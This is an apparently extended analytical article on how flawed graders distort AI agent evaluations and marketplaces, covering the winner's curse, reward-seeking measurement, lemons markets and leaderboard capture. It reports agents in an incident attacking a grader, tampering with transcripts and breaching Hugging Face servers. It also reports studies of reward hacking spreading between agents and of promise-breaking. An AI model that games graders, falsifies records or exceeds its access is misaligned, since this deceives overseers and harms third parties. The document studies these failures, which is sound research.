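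Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right flag for any task. They did not think they could use these flags, because they had concluded from ExploitGym's published description that the grader would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended weakness. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, since they expected the grader to notice that the flag appeared too early in the transcript.

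As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's grader did not perform this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways around the check. Groups tried to replace the target software with an easier version, alter the records of their actions, or interfere with the grading. One agent coordinated much of this work. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that the rest could learn more about the grader.

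The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. The agents hoped to find other ExploitGym runs there that would reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board during this period, more than 90% quickly joined. Their reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the shared project and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

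Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how the grader worked was probably a more important motive for the attack than stealing the benchmark's solutions. The agents could already generate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would not have helped them much. An early account, *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, made the attack look more like theft by emphasising that the agents had reached the solutions in Hugging Face's database.

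At least 20% of the agents that the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader rather than human readers. As of 13 July, the agents had not found a way to change earlier records. A grader that relies on transcripts therefore needs records that the agent can't influence, such as the signed ones in Ghosh's system.

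These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their account of the agents' motives also relies heavily on written reasoning, which AISI found to be incomplete evidence.

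### What the grader contributed

A grader that checks only for a flag gives zero both to an agent that shows a task is impossible and to one that does nothing. The same problem would arise in the importer's marketplace if a file of sample invoices were damaged. An honest agent would report that nobody can read the file and would lose the $500 to an agent that invented the entries.

The operator could accept a well-supported report of impossibility as a correct answer. Some agents might then declare every hard task impossible, so someone has to check these reports. The operator can also include a few tasks known to be impossible, to catch agents that invent results, and a few that only look impossible, to catch agents that give up too easily.

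It is less clear how much agents should know about the grader. If the ExploitGym agents had known that their grader didn't read transcripts, they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, but they could have used the generated flags to get false passes. They seem to have avoided this simplest cheat and turned to more elaborate ones because they expected a check. Telling agents exactly what the grader checks is safer when the checks still work when agents know about them, and when the agents can't access the grader or its records.

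### Better behaviour or better guesses

On Gray Swan's test, newer models tend to cheat less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the comparison is imperfect because Flash is Google's name for its lighter models.

Other tests show no such decline. In Cursor's comparison, the gap between the harnesses grew from one version of Opus to the next. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, took forbidden attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. To measure what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such actions.

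Where rates of gaming are falling, the models may simply be behaving better. Developers have known about the problem for some time. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they try to detect and prevent cheating during training and to reduce it in the models they release. If this works, a model that notices a shortcut avoids it because the user would not want the model to take it.

The models may also have become better at guessing what graders reward. A test for cheating rewards not cheating, so a model that cares only about the grader's verdict would behave just like an honest one, as long as it expected the grader to catch and punish cheating. The difference would matter to the importer, because an honest agent would handle credit notes properly even if the oracle never checked them, while the other would do so only if it expected a check.

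### Measuring reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency *reward-seeking* and define it as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from gaming, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can do excellent work if it believes that the grader rewards excellent work. In one of their examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

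To measure the tendency, Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether their behaviour changed too. They started with choices that make no difference to how a program runs, such as single or double quotation marks. The method has three steps:

1. Generate thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
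2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses single quotation marks.

The measure is the difference between the two copies,

gap = *R*(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − *R*(grader prefers double, users prefer single),

where *R* is the share of programs with single quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

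Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model might not believe the prompt or might recognise that it was being tested. The grader's preferences also have to conflict with the users', because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same thing and follow the grader to please the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

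In one honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but it can complete the task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
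|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finished tasks roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it had learned anything from the documents, so the largest effect came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty, which would have made the model look fairly honest. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

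The method also worked reasonably well on models whose aims the researchers already knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and in most cases the method identified the right aim. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

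These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not that this explains the low rates on Gray Swan's test. The versions of o3 had no safety training, OpenAI did not release them in that form, and the models at the top of Gray Swan's list are much newer. The results do give a reason to doubt that training against cheating always makes a model more honest, since it might only teach the model which kinds of cheating graders punish.

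### Evidence that would decide the question

Researchers could distinguish better behaviour from better guesses about the grader by testing what a model does when it believes that the grader rewards cheating, or that nobody is grading. The most direct test would apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to the models that now have low cheating rates. If GPT-6.2 Astra still refused shortcuts after learning that graders reward them and users do not, that would be strong evidence of better behaviour. If it began to cheat, its low rate would more likely reflect a good guess about Gray Swan's grader. Developers are best placed to run this test because it requires training the model further, and they could repeat it at several stages to see when the tendency appears.

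A simpler version, which only describes the grader in the prompt, is easier to fool. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Either a reward-seeking model or an honest one could do this.

Testing models with unfamiliar shortcuts would help too. If a model has only learned which tricks graders catch, its use of those tricks should decrease more than its use of new ones. Efroni planted exploits partly to see whether instructions against cheating also prevent exploits that the instructions did not anticipate. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar shortcuts across several generations of models would show whether the models also avoid shortcuts that their developers had not thought of.

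Ordinary use is another source of evidence. If agents have become more honest, false reports of success should become rarer in sessions like those Zhang studied, as well as in tests. A drop only in tests would suggest that agents have become better at guessing when they are being tested. This comparison needs repeated samples of similar work, and it could still mislead, because a model may also expect someone to check its real work.

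Researchers can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to exploit from ones that are not, and that this distinction became stronger during training. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. If the same intervention made a model that rarely cheats do so much more often, that model's restraint would seem to depend on its expectations about the grader, provided that the intervention had not disrupted other parts of its behaviour.

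## What competition does to a flawed score

Even if all hundred agents in the importer's marketplace are honest, the winner's score is likely to be too high, because a program can come first by being good, by benefiting from the oracle's errors, or both.

### The winner's curse

Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil lease tends to win it and pay too much. A simple model shows how large the effect is in a contest. Let the score be

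*S* = *Q* + *E*,

where *Q* is true quality and *E* is the oracle's error. Both are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program with *Q* = 0 is average, and one with *Q* = 1 is one standard deviation better.

1. The variances of *Q* and *E* add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The expected winning score is therefore 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.
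3. Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The winner's expected quality is 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

A perfect oracle would pick the best program, with an expected quality of 2.51. For *N* agents and any standard deviations σ(*Q*) and σ(*E*), the winner's expected error is

*m*(*N*) × σ(*E*)² / √(σ(*Q*)² + σ(*E*)²),

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an equivalent formula. Replacing σ(*E*)² with σ(*Q*)² in the numerator gives the winner's expected quality.

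| Agents | Winning score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More contestants still help here, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. But the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality grows just as fast. This matters when the importer compares the winner with something outside the contest. If a human programmer would deliver a quality of 2.2, a winner with a score of 3.55 looks much better but is probably worse.

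Reducing the error can help more than adding agents. An operator who can run 200 gradings could score 200 agents once each, for an expected quality of 1.94. Scoring 100 agents twice each and averaging the results would give 2.05, if the two gradings' errors are independent.

On a large benchmark, the winner's curse is small but not negligible. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, which then had 173 entries and 500 tasks. They drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After adjusting for sample size, they concluded that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were too close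 together to rank reliably. The method measures only the luck that comes from the choice of tasks, so it would not detect a fault in the oracle.

The effect is much larger when a developer uses a short test to choose between versions of an agent. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In runs where Hu and Tang also scored every proposal on 600 separate questions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

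### When more contestants make the winner worse

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. In the model above, an error of more than 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million submissions. Real oracles can make such errors far more often, for example through a bug that gives full marks to a program that crashes.

Suppose each honest program also has a 1% chance of triggering a bug that adds 10 to its score, regardless of its quality. With 10 agents, the winner's expected quality falls only slightly, from 1.09 to 0.99. With 100 agents it falls from 1.77 to 0.77, which is worse than with 10 agents. This happens because the chance that at least one program triggers the bug has risen from about 10% to 63%, and a program that wins this way is often no better than average. With 1,000 agents the expected quality recovers to about 1.1, because around ten programs trigger the bug and the oracle can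 still rank them. With a perfect oracle, the expected quality for 1,000 agents would be 3.24.

If the size of the bonus also varies without a practical limit, even this recovery can disappear. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results about selecting work whose score is above a threshold *t*, assuming that error is independent of quality:

- If the probability of large errors falls fast enough, as it does for normal errors, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected work grows without limit as *t* rises.
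- If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are comparatively common, and quality is not, the expected quality of the selected work approaches the average for all work. Selection then achieves nothing.

The results differ because a very high score most likely comes from high quality plus a large error when errors are normally distributed, but from ordinary quality plus one enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that some heavy-tailed errors can make the score negatively correlated with the goal, so that raising the score does harm.

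Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. Most score distributions looked roughly normal, and an automated search for text that one model would score highly found only small rewards. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but other oracles make enormous errors, such as giving BenchJack near-perfect scores for no work. An exploit also breaks the assumption of independence if agents use it mainly when their work is poor.

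### How winning spreads gaming

Even a few gamers can change who wins. Suppose that in the earlier contest with normal errors, 5 of the 100 agents use a trick that adds 2 to their scores but nothing to their quality. The best score among the five gamers averages 3.64, slightly above the 3.52 for the best of the 95 honest agents, so a gamer wins about half the time. The top-scoring gamer's expected quality is only 0.82, compared with 1.76 for the top-scoring honest agent.

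The damage grows if others copy the winners. An owner may adopt the winning method, a developer may train on winning entries, or a marketplace may send more work to agents with high scores. Let *p* be the share of agents that game, and suppose that others copy a gamer *w* times as often as an honest agent. The share in the next round is

*p*′ = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

The odds of gaming, *p*/(1 − *p*), therefore multiply by *w* in every round. If gamers start at 5% of the agents, the odds are 1 to 19. With *w* = 1.5, ten rounds multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, about 57.7, which brings them to roughly 3 to 1, or about 75% of the agents.

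Suppose honest agents do work worth 70 points and score 70, while agents that game the score do work worth 50 and score 80.

| Round | Share of gamers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 29% | 72.9 | 64.3 |
| 10 | 75% | 77.5 | 55.0 |
| 15 | 96% | 79.6 | 50.8 |

Scores rise steadily while the work gets worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as people copy what scores well. A smaller advantage only delays the outcome. With *w* = 1.1, gamers become the majority after about 31 rounds instead of 8. In practice *w* would change over time, for instance when an operator fixes the exploit or when gamers mostly compete with each other.

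Early success can also persist without copying, because users return to what has worked for them. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users choosing between AI systems that answered factual questions. The users gradually came to prefer systems that had answered them correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate system, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it was present from the start, but 36.0% when it entered at the halfway point. A market share in proportion to its benchmark score would have been 28.9%. The simulation was small, but it suggests that an undeserved early score could affect an agent's business long after the oracle's operator corrects the score.

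### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Agents can also copy each other directly, within a single job. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. The tasks were programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

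When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Most of the experiments gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each program "accepted" or "rejected". When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Some teams started cheating without an earlier example to copy. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a true statement in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that statement, 30 of 68 agents working alone ignored an explicit rule and cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

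Catching cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. This fell to 68% among agents who also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, because the same code spread much more with that label. The code also shows agents a method that works, which may be why some copied it even after a rejection. Warnings from honest agents helped most before the oracle had approved anything. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% still copied one labelled as accepted.

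Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Each network began with one planted cheater. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After the first round, cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments that changed only a label. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

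The cheating carried over only partly to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The setting is artificial. Every task was a programming problem that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most of the results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models differed a lot. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. These results don't show which company's models are safer, because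 Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Cheating can also spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that this happened among DeepMind agents that shared a library of accepted proofs. A model's cheating rate when tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in a market where agents can read each other's graded work.

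### When buyers stop paying for quality

Gaming also affects buyers, who eventually notice that a high score no longer guarantees good work. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen next, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons"), but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

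Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, apply the argument to AI systems. If a share *λ* of them are lemons, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most

(1 − *λ*) × value of a good system + *λ* × value of a lemon.

Suppose a good invoice program is worth $800 to a buyer and costs $450 to build, while a bad one is worth $100 and costs $20. If scores no longer separate the two, a buyer will pay at most 800 − 700*λ* dollars, where *λ* is the share of programs that are bad. When 5% are bad, that is $765, and good programs are still profitable. Once more than half are bad, the price falls below the $450 it costs to build a good one. If all gamers deliver bad programs and spread at the rate in the table, this happens in the eighth round. Honest developers then leave or start delivering bad programs too, and the price falls towards $100. Buyers can no longer find a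 good program, even if they are willing to pay what it costs to build.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that markets for agents already have this structure. Common systems for connecting agents let each one list its skills, but have no field for how often it succeeds. A developer who pays for careful testing publishes the same listing as one who doesn't, and earns no more for it. A quality oracle is supposed to make the difference visible, but once agents learn to game it, its score becomes another claim anyone can make. The paper is theoretical and contains no new measurements.

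A market can reward the wrong agents even when none of them is hiding anything, because agents, unlike Akerlof's car owners, often don't know how good they are. *MarketBench* asked six models to predict whether they would solve each of 93 programming tasks. The models each solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. In simulated auctions with bids calculated from these predictions, the overconfident Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 84.6% of the time and the underconfident GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both had solved 80.6% of the tasks.

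Buyers may not behave as Akerlof's theory predicts either. Erlei and colleagues had 330 people make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgment or choose one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Participants who had no information about the systems learned little from experience. They used the systems too rarely when three of the ten were lemons, and too often when nine were. Buyers like these could go on losing money in a bad market for a long time.

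An imperfect label helped these participants, but only when lemons were not too common. All the good systems and a third of the lemons had a high-accuracy label. When three of the ten systems were lemons, seven of the eight labelled systems were good, and participants who saw the labels earned significantly more. When nine were lemons, only one of the four labelled systems was good, and seeing the labels did not significantly increase earnings.

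Evidence from a market for human freelancers suggests that a signal of quality can become less informative once it is easy to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied programming jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, a one-standard-deviation increase in how well an application was tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Once anyone could generate a tailored application, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

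Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without this signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also found that cover letters on the platform became less informative, but it found no evidence of an effect on overall matching rates or wages. Neither outcome measures whether the best workers got the jobs, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Employers in that market also had other information, such as past reviews, though forged ratings could make those reviews less useful.

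### A market in which the buyer is the grader

Letting the buyer act as the oracle might avoid these problems, because the buyer suffers from bad work. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested such a market with 25 agents, which were based on five language models and had different specialist skills. In each round, every agent received tasks from a simulated owner and had to hire another agent to do them. It chose between sealed bids, inspected the finished work and decided whether to pay the full winning bid or less, down to half. The tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the researchers knew the true score of each piece of work, but the buyer didn't.

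When agents traded, the surplus per completed task (the quality-adjusted value of the work minus computing costs) was 1.58 times as high as when they did their own tasks, and average quality was also higher. This compares two complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from competition and how much from matching tasks with specialists.

The grading was much less successful. Buyers could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for work with a true score between 0 and 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also underpaid for 14% of adequate work (a true score of at least 0.5), paying less than 95% of the bid.

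A buyer who grades the work has a reason to be too strict. On a $500 bid, a harsh verdict saves the buyer up to $250, and the buyer still keeps the work. The buyer loses money by passing bad work, but only the seller loses when good work is failed. The seller's record also suffers, because the market stores the share of each bid that was paid. The experiment can't distinguish deliberate underpayment from honest mistakes. Instructions to be honest did not consistently reduce underpayment, which suggests that at least some buyers couldn't judge the work.

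The market gave buyers some reason to pay fairly, because sellers could see buyers' payment histories. Models whose agents paid a larger share of their bids also tended to have agents that ended up richer (a correlation of 0.44). It is not clear that paying more made them richer, since a more capable model might both earn more and grade better.

Stronger competition significantly reduced both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth. In the standard market, the operator removed the poorest agent every six rounds and copied the richest. Under "fierce selection", it removed three agents every three rounds, six times the usual rate. Liu and colleagues don't isolate the cause. Wealth after three rounds may reflect luck and grading errors more than wealth after six does, so the market may have removed good agents and copied lucky ones more often. Faster replacement also leaves agents less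 time to build trading relationships and gives them less reason to protect their reputations.

### What a fair contest needs from its oracle

In a fair contest, the oracle's systematic error has to be the same for all entrants, since only then does it cancel out, as it failed to do in Chen's experiments. An LLM judge that prefers one writing style would give some entrants a bonus that others don't get. (With a fixed pass mark, even an equal bonus for everyone would let bad work through.)

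The random errors also need to be about equally large for everyone. Suppose a judge grades programs with an error of standard deviation 1 in a common programming language and 2 in a rarer one. If 50 agents use each language and are equally good on average, the best score averages 5.03 in the rarer language and 3.18 in the common one. The winner will usually come from the group that the judge grades less reliably, even though that group's top scorer has an expected quality of 1.01, compared with 1.59 for the other group's. An operator can look for such differences by scoring work of known quality from each kind of entrant and comparing both the average error and its spread.

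Accuracy also matters most at the top of the range. Suppose an oracle ranks the hundred programs correctly except that it reverses the order of the best ten. It orders more than 99% of all pairs correctly but picks the tenth-best program. A second oracle that ranks the best ten correctly and orders the other 90 at random below them gets only about 60% of pairs right, yet it picks the best program. Overall agreement with human graders is therefore a poor test of an oracle that has to choose a single winner.

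Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, found a similar pattern in training. In their theoretical analysis, a reward that correctly ranked only the best 10% of answers gave nearly the best possible results under moderately strong optimisation. Errors among the best answers ruined the results under strong optimisation. They improved rubrics by having a model compare two answers and add criteria that distinguished them. On medical questions, a model trained with the original rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time. Comparing two good answers raised this to 22.4%, comparing two excellent ones to 26.5%, and comparing four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

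The importer's marketplace could apply this by building its rubric around differences between the strongest submissions and then testing the finalists again on new invoices. The new scores would not include the luck that made them finalists. But if the operator uses the new scores to choose the winner, it needs another test to get an unbiased estimate of that program's quality. Even that estimate can be imprecise. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a measured improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

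Finally, agents must do worse by gaming than by working honestly. In the copying model, this means keeping *w* below 1. If others copied gamers only 0.8 times as often as honest agents, the gamers' share would fall from 75% to about 25% in ten rounds. In Mittal's monetary version of the condition, the expected cost of a false claim must exceed what the agent gains from it. Audits and reputation penalties can raise that cost, but Vaid's results suggest that timing matters too. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. The importer's marketplace would therefore need to run those tests before announcing a winner or showing the winning program to other agents.

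## How an oracle is captured

Suppose agent 37's owner persuades the marketplace to change the rubric, and the agent's program then scores higher without any changes, even though it still has the credit-note bug. This is capture rather than gaming, because the owner changed the oracle instead of the work.

Gaming and capture need different fixes. Better tests stop many kinds of gaming, but they help little if an interested party chooses them. Capture can happen without a bribe, because a grader that relies on one company for its income or evidence may favour that company unintentionally.

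### Writing the standard

In the weighted rubric for the invoice job, credit notes counted for 15%, and agent 37 beat agent 62 by 0.83 to 0.73 despite getting every credit note wrong. If credit notes count for 25% and the other weights shrink in proportion, agent 62 wins by 0.76 to 0.73. The winner changes at about 23%. Reasonable people could defend either weight, so an owner who helps set the weights can decide which agent wins without asking for anything that looks odd.

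Outsiders can trace such influence through the rule change itself if the operator publishes the old rule, the new rule and everyone's scores under both. Arena, which runs a widely used public ranking of AI models, publishes part of this information. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the company redefined two of its scores for agents in autumn 2026. The first used to measure whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that needed no correction earned nothing. It now counts every turn that Arena can judge. The second used to measure how quickly a model recovered from command-line errors, and now measures how rarely the model makes them. An LLM judge now decides what counts as an error, replacing a set of fixed rules.

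Both changes look like improvements, because models got no credit under the old scores for getting things right the first time. The changes also help particular companies. Arena wrote that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score did not reflect this advantage. It addressed the explanation to "the community and our customers". The log contains no sign that a customer asked for either change. Arena also promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new rules, which would let outsiders work out who gained.

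### Paying and choosing the grader

Arena's customers include companies that it ranks. It sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how its users rate models, and this service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

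This gives Arena a reason to keep those companies happy, but it isn't evidence that any score is biased. Such evidence would be hard to find, because nobody has a true ranking of chatbots to compare the scores with. Bias in pollution readings is easier to study, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit from a certified private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator withdraw its certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while measuring everything properly cost around 40,000 at a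 typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
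- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits were false passes, meaning they reported a reading within the legal limit when the repeat measurement was above it. The new system lowered the false-pass rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

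Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that did not pay them. The improvement therefore came from the contract, not from better auditors joining the new scheme.

Plants gained from the old arrangement by avoiding penalties, and auditors gained by keeping clients and skipping costly measurements. This left two signs. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than implausibly clean results, and they charged less for an audit than it cost to do one. An operator could look for both signs in a market for graders, where the first might appear as an unusual number of scores just above the pass mark.

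The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat measurements do little if plants can still pick their auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the work. The researchers also have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

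*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends assigning verifiers at random in markets where AI agents do software work, because an agent and its verifier could otherwise agree on false approvals. The paper proposes a design but doesn't test it. Applying the Gujarat rules to the importer's marketplace would mean taking a flat fee from every job, drawing graders by lot, and grading one submission in five a second time. The second grading has to be more trustworthy than the first, which is feasible for invoice entries with known answers but much harder for a legal memo.

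### Privileged access to a leaderboard

Some companies can learn more from an oracle than their competitors can, or keep unfavourable results private. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Arena, then known as Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings using a version of the Bradley–Terry method.

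*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million such comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, saw the scores privately, and could publish only the best one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The study found no academic laboratory with private versions during the study period.

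To see what a company gains from this, researchers entered the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores don't show a real difference. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise. If the margins of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average. Arena estimates this excess at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. The two estimates are compatible because more votes mean less noise.

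The simulation by Singh and colleagues suggests larger gains, but it is weak evidence for their size. The paper reports a gain of 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena also objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose.

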